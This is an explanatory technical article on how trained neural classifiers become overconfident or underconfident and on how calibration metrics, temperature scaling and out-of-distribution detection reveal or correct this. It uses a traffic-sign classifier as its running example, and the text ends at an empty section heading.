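# Overconfidence and underconfidence in trained neural classifiers, and how out-of-distribution detection helps to find them

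## What confidence, learning failure and out-of-distribution detection mean

A neural classifier is a neural network that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. With each prediction it outputs a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that users commonly read as the chance that the prediction is correct. A classifier is overconfident if, for example, it assigns 0.99 to predictions of which a fifth are wrong, and underconfident if it assigns 0.60 to predictions that are nearly always right. The same classifier may be both, on different kinds of input. One cause of these errors is faulty learning, where the network had too few examples of something or picked up a misleading cue. Out-of-distribution detection, a family of methods that flag inputs unlike a model's training data, can help find these faults, although researchers developed it mainly to catch kinds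 of object that the training data never contained.

A traffic-sign classifier in a car is a useful example. A camera supplies the picture, other software cuts out the patch that contains a sign, and the classifier assigns the patch to one of several dozen sign types. Much research on this task uses the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023) describes it as having 51,840 images in 43 classes, some with far more images than others, and signs between 15 and 250 pixels across. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) uses pictures from this benchmark to study a passenger car driving in Germany in all weathers, sometimes with a steamed-up lens.

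### From image to confidence

Suppose the camera in such a car photographs a 50 km/h sign at dusk. The network passes the pixel values through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. The last hidden layer outputs perhaps a few hundred numbers, called features. Together they summarise the properties of the image that the network learned to use for telling signs apart, such as a red ring or the curve of a digit, though a single feature seldom corresponds to just one such property.

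For each of the 43 classes k, the network then multiplies the features h by a list of learned weights wₖ, adds up the products and adds a constant bₖ. The result is the class's raw score, or logit, zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale. Suppose the dusk image gets logits of 5 for "50", 3 for "80", 2 for "30" and −5 for each of the other forty signs.

A formula named softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

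pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponentials of 5, 3 and 2 are about 148, 20 and 7, and all 43 exponentials sum to about 176. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives "50" a probability of 0.84, "80" 0.11 and "30" 0.04, and the other forty signs share the remaining 0.01. The classifier predicts "50", and its confidence is 0.84, the largest of the 43 probabilities.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. It also assigns no probability to "none of these". If the cropping software passes on a round advertisement by mistake, the 43 probabilities still sum to one, and the largest of them can be high.

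The formula also doesn't make 0.84 a true frequency. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) gives the usual condition for that: among all predictions made with confidence p, the probability of a correct one must equal p, for every p from 0 to 1. A classifier that meets this condition is calibrated, so of 1,000 predictions made with confidence 0.9, 900 are correct. A classifier is overconfident if its confidence is higher than the share of correct predictions, as when only 800 of those 1,000 are correct, and underconfident if its confidence is lower than that share, as when 970 are correct.

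Overconfidence and underconfidence describe groups of predictions, since a single prediction is either right or wrong. Whether a classifier is overconfident can therefore depend on the choice of group. A classifier can be calibrated over all of a country's road signs and still be badly overconfident on one type of sign, if underconfidence on the others offsets it.

### The regions of Hodge, Paterson and Habli

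*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) surveys how detectors can support the argument that a self-driving car or a robot is safe. It divides the world into regions that help show where to look for such a group. The largest region, W, holds everything the system could ever encounter. C, the operating domain, is the part of W in which the engineers intend the system to be safe. (Engineers usually write "operational design domain".) For the car of Groß and colleagues, C is roughly Germany, with its roads and weather. For a car that must drive itself anywhere, C is the same as W. M is the part of C that the trained model covers, and B labels the gaps inside M where the model still goes wrong.

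Three traffic signs show the differences. A Chinese sign in front of a car built for the European market lies outside the operating domain. The classifier has no correct class for it and was not meant to have one. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the model may not learn it if only a handful of training images contain it. The sign then falls in the part of C that M does not cover. The third sign falls in B. The developers chose the training settings to get the highest overall score, and the resulting model never learned this sign.

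That last case can happen because a rare sign has little effect on overall accuracy. In a training set of 40,000 images, a sign with 200 images makes up half a percent. Those images may well be enough to learn from, but a network that gets all of them wrong loses only half a percentage point of accuracy. A developer who compares settings by overall accuracy can easily pick one that leaves the network unable to recognise the sign.

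A learning failure is a region of inputs inside the operating domain that the model learned too little about or learned wrongly. Region B is the clearest example, and Hodge and colleagues attribute it to both insufficient and erroneous learning. Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from which they took their regions of uncertainty, helps to separate these two causes. It explains that a model too simple for its task, or one with too little data, can ignore relevant relations between the input and the right output, while a model too complex for its task can fit irrelevant noise.

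With traffic signs, insufficient learning might mean that the network responds to the red ring of a speed limit sign but hardly to the digits, so that "30" and "80" get nearly equal logits. Erroneous learning might mean that every training picture of some warning sign came from the same wooded road, and the network learned to associate the sign with the dark green behind it. It would then give that class a high logit whenever there are trees in the background. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, describe the same fault in a household robot that identifies cooking items by the kitchen around them and fails to identify a pan on a sofa. More data of the same kind would probably correct the insufficient learning but could reinforce the erroneous learning.

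Poor results on rare traffic signs are harder to place than the map suggests, because a shortage of data may not fully explain them. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023), which presents a large collection of driving data, reports very good results on common signs such as pedestrian crossings, but a markedly lower score when every class counts equally. Its example of a rare sign is a warning about polar bears. Yet *Improving traffic sign recognition by active search* (2021) reports that a classifier can separate rare signs from the others rather well after training on one or a few examples. The researchers searched unlabelled frames for the ones the classifier rated most likely to show a rare sign. They were surprised that this worked, because most of the probabilities were very low. The network had learned something useful about these signs, but its probabilities badly understated it. It is partly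 a matter of taste whether to attribute this underconfidence to the data or the training.

Hodge and colleagues do not consistently separate the two either. In the caption to their map, they attribute the uncovered part of C to insufficient or erroneous data, and B to insufficient or erroneous learning. In their later section on training and verification, they attribute B to all four causes. The caption's version is more useful for repairs because it separates cases that need more or better images from those that need different training. But a wrong prediction alone is not enough to identify its cause, so telling these cases apart takes an investigation.

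### What counts as out of distribution

Strictly, an input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that the training data represent, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. The Chinese sign is therefore OOD. The rare sign is arguably in-distribution, because the training data do contain it, perhaps about as often as it appears on the roads. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model may predict poorly on rare inputs that its finite training set hardly represented, even when training and test data follow exactly the same distribution. A sign with 200 training images that the network failed to learn is in-distribution by any ordinary reading.

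Hodge and colleagues nonetheless call both the uncovered part of C and the gaps in B out-of-distribution with respect to the model. They follow *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which brought OOD detection and four related problems, including anomaly detection and novelty detection, into one framework. But Yang and colleagues still define each problem by some difference between unusual inputs and normal ones. Counting a model's errors on ordinary inputs as out-of-distribution stretches the term further, and Hodge and colleagues do not do so consistently. When they discuss types of detector, they describe region B as in-distribution data that cause wrong predictions.

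Other researchers prefer separate names. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct. They argue that a monitor should look for inputs outside that scope, partly because nobody can say exactly where a distribution ends. When they brightened the test images for a classifier of ten kinds of everyday object, its accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, but none of these drops marks where the images left the distribution. The model's scope is well defined, though one can check whether an input falls within it only when the right answer is known.

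*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes inputs outside the operating domain, inputs inside the domain but outside the training distribution, and errors on in-distribution inputs. It proposes reserving the name "OOD detector" for methods that look only at the input, because when a detector that reads the model's internal signals raises an alarm, one cannot tell whether the input was unusual or the model misread a normal one. This is a fair objection to using the name more broadly, but either kind of alarm helps to find learning failures. The paper's experiment also shows that training data can fall outside the operating domain. Of 12,212 training images for a system that finds runways during landing, only about 64% lay inside the domain that the team had specified.

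Two more terms describe how data in use can differ from the training data. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for a given input stays the same. For example, a 50 km/h sign is still a 50 km/h sign at night or in fog. Formally, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same, where x is the image and y is its label. In a semantic shift, the labels change. Hodge and colleagues include both the arrival of a new class, such as a newly introduced sign, and a change in what an existing label means.

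The distinction matters when reading the research, because "OOD detection" there usually means detecting new classes. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) counts a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still the correct answer. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) uses "out-of-domain" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably. A good published result for a detector may therefore apply only to unknown objects. A learning failure requires neither kind of shift. It can occur in the middle of the training distribution, for example on a clear day with a sign that the car passes every morning.

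### Filters and wrappers

An OOD detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold to decide whether the system accepts or flags the prediction. Hodge and colleagues sort detectors by where the score comes from. A filter is part of the classifier and uses its internal signals. The simplest example flags every prediction whose confidence is below, say, 0.7. A wrapper is a second algorithm placed around the classifier.

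They claim that filters are efficient because the system runs only one algorithm. But the detector's performance depends closely on the classifier's. For example, if faulty training leads the classifier to give a misread sign a confidence of 0.98, the 0.7 rule accepts the misreading.

They claim that wrappers provide independent judgements that developers can fit to the task, including the detection of errors in region B. They also note a trade-off between the performance of the classifier and that of the wrapper, and that wrappers are often specific to one model. Groß and colleagues, however, built a wrapper that is not tied to one model because it treats the sign classifier as a black box. A decision tree uses factors such as rain and fog to divide driving conditions into groups with similar error rates, and a position check can establish whether the car has left Germany. A wrapper may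 also be only partly independent, because a second model may take the classifier's features as its input and so lack any information they leave out.

Hodge and colleagues state in one sentence that learning failures can lead to over- or underconfidence, then list detectors. They do not explain how a learning failure changes the confidence score, or why it should raise the score in one case and lower it in another. Burton and Herd explain slightly more. They note that learning theory assumes independent samples, enough of them, and the same distribution in training and in use. These conditions often fail in practice, so a softmax output may not indicate the actual probability of being correct. This is a reason to distrust the output, but it does not establish whether the output is too high or too low.

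## Measuring the error in confidence and correcting its average

To find out whether a classifier's confidence is too high or too low, developers compare it with how often the classifier is right. They use labelled images held out from training, because a network usually gets nearly all of its training images right and would seem more accurate on those than it is on new images. For each held-out image, they record the confidence and whether the prediction was correct.

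### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Developers then group predictions with similar confidence into bins, often 10 or 15 of equal width. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from noise. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence.

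Suppose a traffic-sign classifier makes 1,000 predictions on held-out images and, to keep things simple, its confidence takes only three values:

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | +0.08 |

The most common summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, give the usual formula, in which bin m holds nₘ of the n predictions:

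ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The weighted average here is 0.2 · 0.10 + 0.3 · 0 + 0.5 · 0.08 = 0.06, so confidence is off by six percentage points on average.

Unlike ECE, the signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over all predictions, shows whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident on average. Mean confidence is 0.85 and accuracy is 0.83, so the signed gap is +0.02, which indicates slight overconfidence on average. The classifier is clearly overconfident on half of its predictions and underconfident on a fifth of them, but these errors partly cancel in the signed gap.

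It is therefore better to report the two directions separately. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that the calibration error of a two-class classifier splits exactly into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, and they extend the result to the predicted class when there are more than two classes. In the table, the overconfident part is 0.04 and the underconfident part is 0.02. Their sum is the ECE, and their difference is the signed gap.

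### Errors that cancel

Errors can also cancel within a bin, where ECE does not detect them. Suppose the classifier is given 500 common signs and 500 rare ones, and predicts all of them with confidence 0.90. It gets 495 of the common signs and 405 of the rare ones right, so its accuracy is 0.99 on the first group and 0.81 on the second. All 1,000 predictions fall in one bin, and 900 of them are correct, so ECE and the signed gap are both zero and the reliability diagram shows a single point on the diagonal. But the classifier gets 19% of the rare signs wrong, while its confidence implies a 10% chance of error.

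In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for hidden groups of this kind in the predictions of 12 language models on four benchmarks. For each prediction, they subtracted the model's probability from the outcome, which was 1 or 0. They then trained a second model to arrange the inputs so that these differences no longer averaged out among neighbours. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. That region held 41% of the test examples on average. The share may be quite different for image classifiers, and the method doesn't explain why a region is miscalibrated.

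For traffic signs, it is therefore better to measure the gap separately for each class and each condition, such as night, rain or a dirty lens. Researchers call a classifier multicalibrated if it is calibrated within each of many groups. The definition in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) scores a classifier by its worst group, but it effectively multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the data, so a sign that makes up half a percent of the images and has a gap of 0.40 would score only 0.002. For rare signs, the unweighted gap is a better measure.

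In practice, the groups quickly become small. With 43 signs and four conditions there are 172 groups, so 10,000 held-out images leave an average of 58 per group. If the true accuracy in a group is 0.90, the measured accuracy can easily be off by 0.08 in either direction by chance. Even if the classifier were perfectly calibrated, about nine of the 172 groups would fall outside that range. A large gap in one group is therefore a reason to collect more images of that kind before drawing conclusions.

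Video frames of the same subject are similar, so treating them as separate observations makes an estimate of calibration error look more precise than it is. Fifty frames of the same road sign, for example, are closer to one observation than to fifty. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score* (2026), a study of detectors for faked video, compares the ECE of the worst demographic group with the ECE over all frames. Its test set contained only 70 people, so the study estimated the uncertainty by resampling people instead of single frames.

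The result also depends on whether "class" means the true sign or the predicted one. Suppose a set of signs is so far away that nobody could tell a 50 from a 60, and 90% of them are 50s. A classifier that answers "50" with confidence 0.90 every time is calibrated on these images. If the developers group by true sign, however, it looks very overconfident on the 60s, because it gets all of them wrong. Grouping by predicted sign avoids this problem and uses only information available while driving. Grouping by true sign still helps the developers find which signs the network misreads.

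### How bins, sample size and labels distort ECE

The choice of bins affects ECE. If the developers put all 1,000 predictions from the table into one bin, the underconfident and overconfident groups partly cancel and ECE falls from 0.06 to 0.02. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes this problem and the opposite one, that sampling adds error to each bin's average.

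Narrow bins reduce the cancelling but contain fewer predictions. With 20 predictions and a true accuracy of 0.90, a bin's measured accuracy is off by about 0.05 on average. With 2,000 predictions, it is off by about 0.005. Because ECE adds up absolute values, these chance errors accumulate across bins, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets an ECE above zero. Cancelling within bins lowers ECE and noise raises it, which is why some sources claim that ECE is too low and others that it is too high.

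The number of bins matters more when the classifier is well calibrated. On synthetic data, *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) found that ECE varied by up to 0.02 as the number of bins went from 5 to 50. That variation is small compared with the ECE of about 0.43 in the paper's better-calibrated setting, but a difference of 0.02 between two well-calibrated classifiers could easily come from the binning.

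Berta and colleagues tested estimators of calibration error on data where the true error was known. They fitted a model to the outcomes of real classifiers' predictions and drew new labels from that model's probabilities. The median true calibration error of the two-class classifiers was only 0.012. Most estimators that fit and score on the same data overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials. The researchers' own estimator learns a correction on one part of the data and measures how much that correction helps on the rest, so a poor correction lowers the estimate on average. Variants of this estimator overestimated the error in 13 to 34% of trials. On two-class problems, the default version was about as accurate as ordinary ECE with equally many predictions in each bin. The estimator's advantage was clearest on problems with more classes.

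No estimator of calibration error can be reliable for every classifier, because accuracy could in principle rise and fall with confidence too finely for any sample to reveal. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state a lower limit on an estimator's worst-case error that does not shrink as the sample grows. They propose a measure without bins for two-outcome problems, which would include "correct" and "wrong". To compute it, one sorts the predictions by probability, subtracts each probability from its outcome, multiplies neighbouring differences and averages the products. The products average zero in a calibrated classifier, and an error that neighbours share makes them positive. Opposite errors on common and rare signs with the same confidence would still cancel.

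Majority-vote labels can also make a classifier seem underconfident. Suppose 60% of people read each of 100 blurred signs as "30" and 40% read it as "80", and the dataset keeps only the majority answer. A classifier that gives "30" a probability of 0.60 is right every time according to these labels, so it seems underconfident by 0.40. Many tasks have no better source of labels, but a road sign has only one correct reading, which a sharper picture taken closer up can show. If the labels come from such pictures, accuracy on the blurred images does measure how often the classifier is right.

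### What the Brier score and log loss add

Two other scores need no bins because they grade every prediction separately. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. The Brier score adds up squared errors over all classes:

Brier score = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

Here yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For both scores, lower is better.

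The classifier gave the sign photographed at dusk 0.84 for "50", 0.11 for "80" and 0.04 for "30". If the sign is a 50, log loss is 0.17 and the Brier score is 0.04. If it is an 80, log loss is 2.2 and the Brier score is 1.5. If it is one of the forty signs that were given almost no probability, log loss is about 10 while the Brier score is only 1.7. The Brier score cannot exceed 2, but log loss has no upper limit, so a few confidently wrong predictions can dominate its average.

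Both scores are strictly proper, so a classifier gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) explain how each average score splits into calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error is what would remain if someone replaced each output with the actual frequencies of the outcomes when the classifier gives that output. It measures how poorly the outputs distinguish the classes. A classifier may therefore have a lower Brier score only because it is better at recognising signs, so the score alone doesn't establish that it is better calibrated.

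### Calibration is not ranking

A classifier can be calibrated even if its confidence does not help to find its errors. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 0.83 and reports a confidence of 0.83 for every prediction. Its ECE is zero, but no threshold can separate its right predictions from its wrong ones, because they all have the same confidence. To identify errors, the classifier must rank its predictions, giving lower confidence to the wrong ones than to the right ones.

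The Brier score reflects this difference. Here it is the average squared gap between the confidence of each prediction in the table and its outcome, which is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not. The table's classifier scores 0.140, of which 0.005 is calibration error and 0.135 is refinement error. If it always reported 0.83, it would score 0.141, all of it refinement error. Lower scores are better, so the classifier is slightly better overall with its ECE of 0.06 than it would be with a constant confidence and an ECE of zero. Perfect recalibration would lower its score to 0.135.

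*Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) observed this in ten-class classifiers trained on synthetic data in which the classes differed in frequency by up to 30 to 1. Four of the training methods produced classifiers with small ECEs, but their accuracy, with every class weighted equally, was only about 0.16, compared with 0.10 for guessing. Their log losses and Brier scores were close to those of a forecast that gives every class the same probability. The study attributes the small ECEs to predictions that contained little information.

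Even a classifier that ranks its predictions well overall may make confident errors that ECE does not reveal. If 95 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.95 are correct, the bin is perfectly calibrated, but the five wrong predictions have the same confidence as the others. For this reason, Gharoun and colleagues object to judging a classifier by calibration metrics alone. Some recalibration methods even make errors harder to find.

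### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for confidence after training is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one positive number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose an image has logits of 4, 1 and 0. At T = 1, which gives the ordinary softmax output, the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. At T = 2, the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. At T = 0.5, the confidence rises to about 0.997. The probabilities move closer together as the temperature increases.

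Dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change their order, so the predicted class stays the same. If the classifier misread an 80 as a 50, it still does, but with a different confidence. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only method of linearly rescaling the logits that never changes the prediction.

Developers choose T by minimising log loss on a calibration set, a collection of labelled images separate from the training and test images. A fitted T above 1 means the classifier was overconfident on balance, and one below 1 means it was underconfident. Log loss weighs errors differently from the signed gap, so T and the signed gap may not indicate the same direction of error.

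The fit is easy to compute unless the classifier makes no errors on the calibration set. In that case, as Mattei and Loureiro show, lowering the temperature always improves log loss, so the best T is zero and the classifier would assign a confidence of 1 to every prediction. If it made no errors only because the set was too small, this creates overconfidence. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1, but that also rules out correcting genuine underconfidence.

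In *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance*, Albzour and Lam (2026) trained three networks on 962 cervical cell images in four classes. They fitted T on 15% of each training portion and tested the result on separate images. The fitted temperatures averaged 0.25, 0.25 and 0.40, all below 1, so the networks were underconfident. For the best network, ECE fell from 0.073 to 0.004.

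That network really was underconfident, because it was right on 99.7% of the test images and its average confidence was about seven points lower. The temperature is less informative. Each calibration set held only about 115 images, and a network that makes three errors in 962 will often make none in 115. The best network also reached a temperature of 0.25, the lowest the search allowed, every time, as one would expect if the calibration sets contained no errors. Albzour and Lam suggest a wider search, but without more errors in the calibration sets, that might only give a lower temperature.

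On ordinary image benchmarks the correction usually goes the other way. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Temperature scaling reduced log loss from 2.98 to 1.78 and the Brier score from 0.60 to 0.53, while accuracy stayed at 65.0%. A network whose last layer learned more slowly than the rest had a log loss of 1.08 and a Brier score of 0.41 without any correction after training. Its accuracy was also higher, at 70.5%, so some of that advantage came from classifying more pictures correctly.

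### Where one temperature falls short

A single temperature cannot correct both underconfidence on some images and overconfidence on others. In the earlier example, the classifier has confidence 0.90 on 500 common and 500 rare signs. Suppose that it always gives the remaining 0.10 to a single rival sign, which is the right answer whenever the prediction is wrong. The common signs would need a temperature of about 0.48 to raise their confidence to 0.99, and the rare signs would need about 1.5 to lower theirs to 0.81. Fitting one temperature to all 1,000 images gives exactly T = 1, which leaves every confidence at 0.90.

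In the example with three levels of confidence, under the same assumption about a single rival, the best temperature is about 1.55. It lowers the confidence of the largest group from 0.98 to 0.925, close to the group's accuracy of 0.90. But it also lowers confidence from 0.80 to 0.71 in the group that was calibrated, and from 0.60 to 0.565 in the group that was already underconfident. Log loss falls from 0.48 to 0.45 because the most confident errors add less to it, but ECE rises from 0.06 to nearly 0.07.

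Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly found that temperature scaling reduced their language models' calibration error over all the data. It reduced the error less consistently within the overconfident and underconfident regions, and often increased it in well-calibrated regions. A correction that varied with the input reduced the error in both overconfident and underconfident regions, and helped most where calibration differed most between inputs.

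Confidence can also be corrected separately for each class. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives each class its own temperature, chosen so that the mean confidence equals that class's accuracy. Vector scaling, which *probly* (2026) describes, multiplies each class's logit by its own factor and adds its own constant, so 43 signs require fitting 86 numbers. Unlike a single temperature, vector scaling can change the predicted class.

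There is good evidence that such corrections can help. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, mostly on tabular data. On 20 combinations of image dataset and network, the uncorrected classifier beat fewer than a fifth of the methods on the Brier score. The best method beat nearly 95% of the others, and vector scaling came third. The best method lets every class's logit influence every other class, which would take 1,892 parameters for 43 signs. It restrains these parameters with penalties suited to the number of images and classes. Without such penalties, the same kind of correction barely improved on a single temperature, because it fitted the noise in the calibration set.

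The shortage of data is worse for rare signs. Ten calibration images of a sign are barely enough to fit one temperature for it. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) found much larger calibration errors in models trained on versions of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes, and most of the correction methods it compared became sharply worse as the imbalance grew. It points out that common classes dominate the confidence ranges that contain most predictions, so a correction based on confidence mainly fits those classes.

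*Clustered Calibration* (2025) objects that a separate correction for each class still averages over everything within the class. For example, the network that learned to associate a warning sign with trees may be overconfident about that sign on wooded roads and underconfident about it in town, and a single temperature for the sign would be a compromise between the two. Temperatures also depend on the conditions in the calibration set, so they can fail when the weather or the camera changes.

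*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) uses two datasets that record how people disagree about the answer. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human answers for each of 10,000 small pictures, and ChaosNLI has 100 judgements for each question about whether one sentence follows from another. Dogah tested three image networks on the pictures and three language models on each of two sets of questions, nine cases in all. In each case, Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to half of the human answers, then compared how closely the probabilities from each matched the distribution of answers in the other half.

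The temperature fitted to single labels did worse in all nine cases. Its Brier score was higher on average by 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language. The temperature fitted to human answers was always higher, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48. This fits the blurred-sign example, where majority labels make a calibrated confidence of 0.60 look underconfident and so lead to a temperature that is too low.

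The consistent direction of the difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dogah chose the second temperature to minimise the score he then used to compare the two. He fitted it on data of the same kind, so it was almost bound to score better. The size of the difference is more informative, and for images it was tiny. For language, the type of label may not be the only cause of the difference. In one set of questions, the temperature fitted to human answers also lowered ECE against single labels, from 0.241 to 0.041 for the smallest model. The use of majority labels cannot explain why a temperature fitted to them does so badly when it is also tested against them. More likely, the examples used to fit it were easier than the ambiguous test questions.

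## How training makes a classifier overconfident

Networks trained on image benchmarks usually need a temperature above 1 to be calibrated, which means their logits are too far apart. The training loss causes much of this overconfidence. Misleading training images and the way networks extrapolate also contribute, and only some of these causes are learning failures.

### Growing margins

Developers usually train a classifier by minimising cross-entropy, which is log loss averaged over the training images. With two classes and a gap g between their logits, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−g)), and the loss on a correct prediction is log(1 + exp(−g)).

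A gap of 3 gives a confidence of 0.953 and a loss of 0.049. If training doubles all the weights and constants in the last layer, the gap becomes 6, the confidence 0.998 and the loss 0.002. The network is no better at telling the classes apart, yet its loss on this image has fallen by about 95%.

The doubling also affects images outside the training set. If the network misclassifies a new image with a gap of 6, it is wrong with confidence 0.998, and its loss on that image is 6.0, up from 3.0 before the doubling. Errors like this would discourage larger weights if they occurred during training. But a large network usually ends up classifying all its training images correctly, so nothing in the loss opposes the growth of the weights.

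Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the growth never ends for a linear classifier with separable training data, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. Larger weights always lower the loss a little further, so no finite weights minimise it. They studied gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. After t steps the weights are approximately

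w(t) ≈ ŵ · log t

An example's margin is the logit of its correct class minus the highest other logit, so it is negative if the prediction is wrong. The fixed vector ŵ points in the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given length. The smallest margin grows with the logarithm of t, so reaching 6 takes about 20 times as many steps as reaching 3.

The slow growth of the weights limits the damage, and continued training keeps improving their direction. This helps to explain why accuracy can rise while the loss on new images gets worse. The theorem covers deep networks only when training changes a single layer. But *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), which tracked the log loss of a 50-layer network through training, also identifies growing weights as a key cause of miscalibration.

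Growing margins raise confidence on all inputs, including signs that the network has learned well. They are not a learning failure, and temperature scaling can reverse a uniform increase, but they can hide a learning failure. For example, if the network misreads a rare sign with a margin of 1, its confidence is 0.73, which falls below a threshold of 0.9, so the prediction is flagged. If the weights then grow fourfold, the confidence rises to 0.98 and the wrong prediction passes the same threshold.

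### What Guo and colleagues found

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made the problem widely known. Research from 2005 had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. The older design's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

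They then varied several properties of such networks. ECE rose considerably with depth and with the number of filters per layer, although even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated. Batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training, improved accuracy slightly but worsened calibration. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration, and strengthening it continued to help well past the point that gave the best accuracy.

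The weight decay result best fits the explanation that margins grow during training, because weight decay directly penalises large weights. Depth and batch normalisation change many things besides the size of the weights, and Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality".

Guo and colleagues also recorded test results throughout the training of a 110-layer network. At epoch 250 (the 250th pass through the training images), they reduced the size of the training steps. Log loss and error rate both dropped immediately. Log loss then began to rise, while the error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They conclude that the same training that improved the network's accuracy made its probabilities worse.

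### Calibration and refinement at different epochs

In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues tracked calibration error and refinement error separately during training. After every epoch, they fitted a temperature on validation images. The resulting drop in loss estimates the calibration error, and the remaining loss estimates the refinement error.

In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, calibration error and refinement error reached their minimums at different epochs. Refinement error was still falling after the total loss had started to rise. Berta and colleagues suggest that this is typical once a network separates its training images well. The network must then make very confident predictions to match its near-perfect accuracy on those images, and that confidence is too high for new images, on which it makes more mistakes. Meanwhile,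 it may still be getting better at telling the classes apart.

They also analyse a simple two-class problem in which the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread. A linear classifier for this problem has an "expertise level", which depends only on the direction of its weights, and a "confidence level", which is the length of the weights relative to the spread of the data. It is calibrated when the two levels are equal. If the confidence level is twice the expertise level, every logit gap is twice as large as it should be. On inputs with a gap of 6, the classifier is then 99.8% confident but right only 95.3% of the time. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 corrects the confidence of every prediction.

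Developers often keep the network from the epoch with the lowest validation loss, which is a compromise between the two errors. Berta and colleagues instead recommend choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, and then applying that temperature. In their tests with two kinds of network on three image datasets, this generally gave a lower test loss than applying temperature scaling to the usual epoch. The results on small tabular datasets were less clear. A developer who chooses the later epoch but forgets to apply the temperature may well end up with a more overconfident network than the one from the usual epoch.

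Stopping training early can in principle prevent overconfidence. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies logistic regression, a linear two-class classifier trained on log loss. The model has more parameters than training examples, so it can separate the training data even though the labels are noisy and the classes overlap. With the right stopping time, its probabilities approach the true ones as the data grows. If training runs to convergence, a constant calibration error remains and the expected log loss on new data is infinite.

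The right stopping time depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice. But Wu and colleagues prove that early stopping and a penalty on large weights produce weight vectors of similar length, within a factor of about 3.4, and broadly similar direction. This similarity may be why both methods reduce overconfidence.

### Margins and curvature

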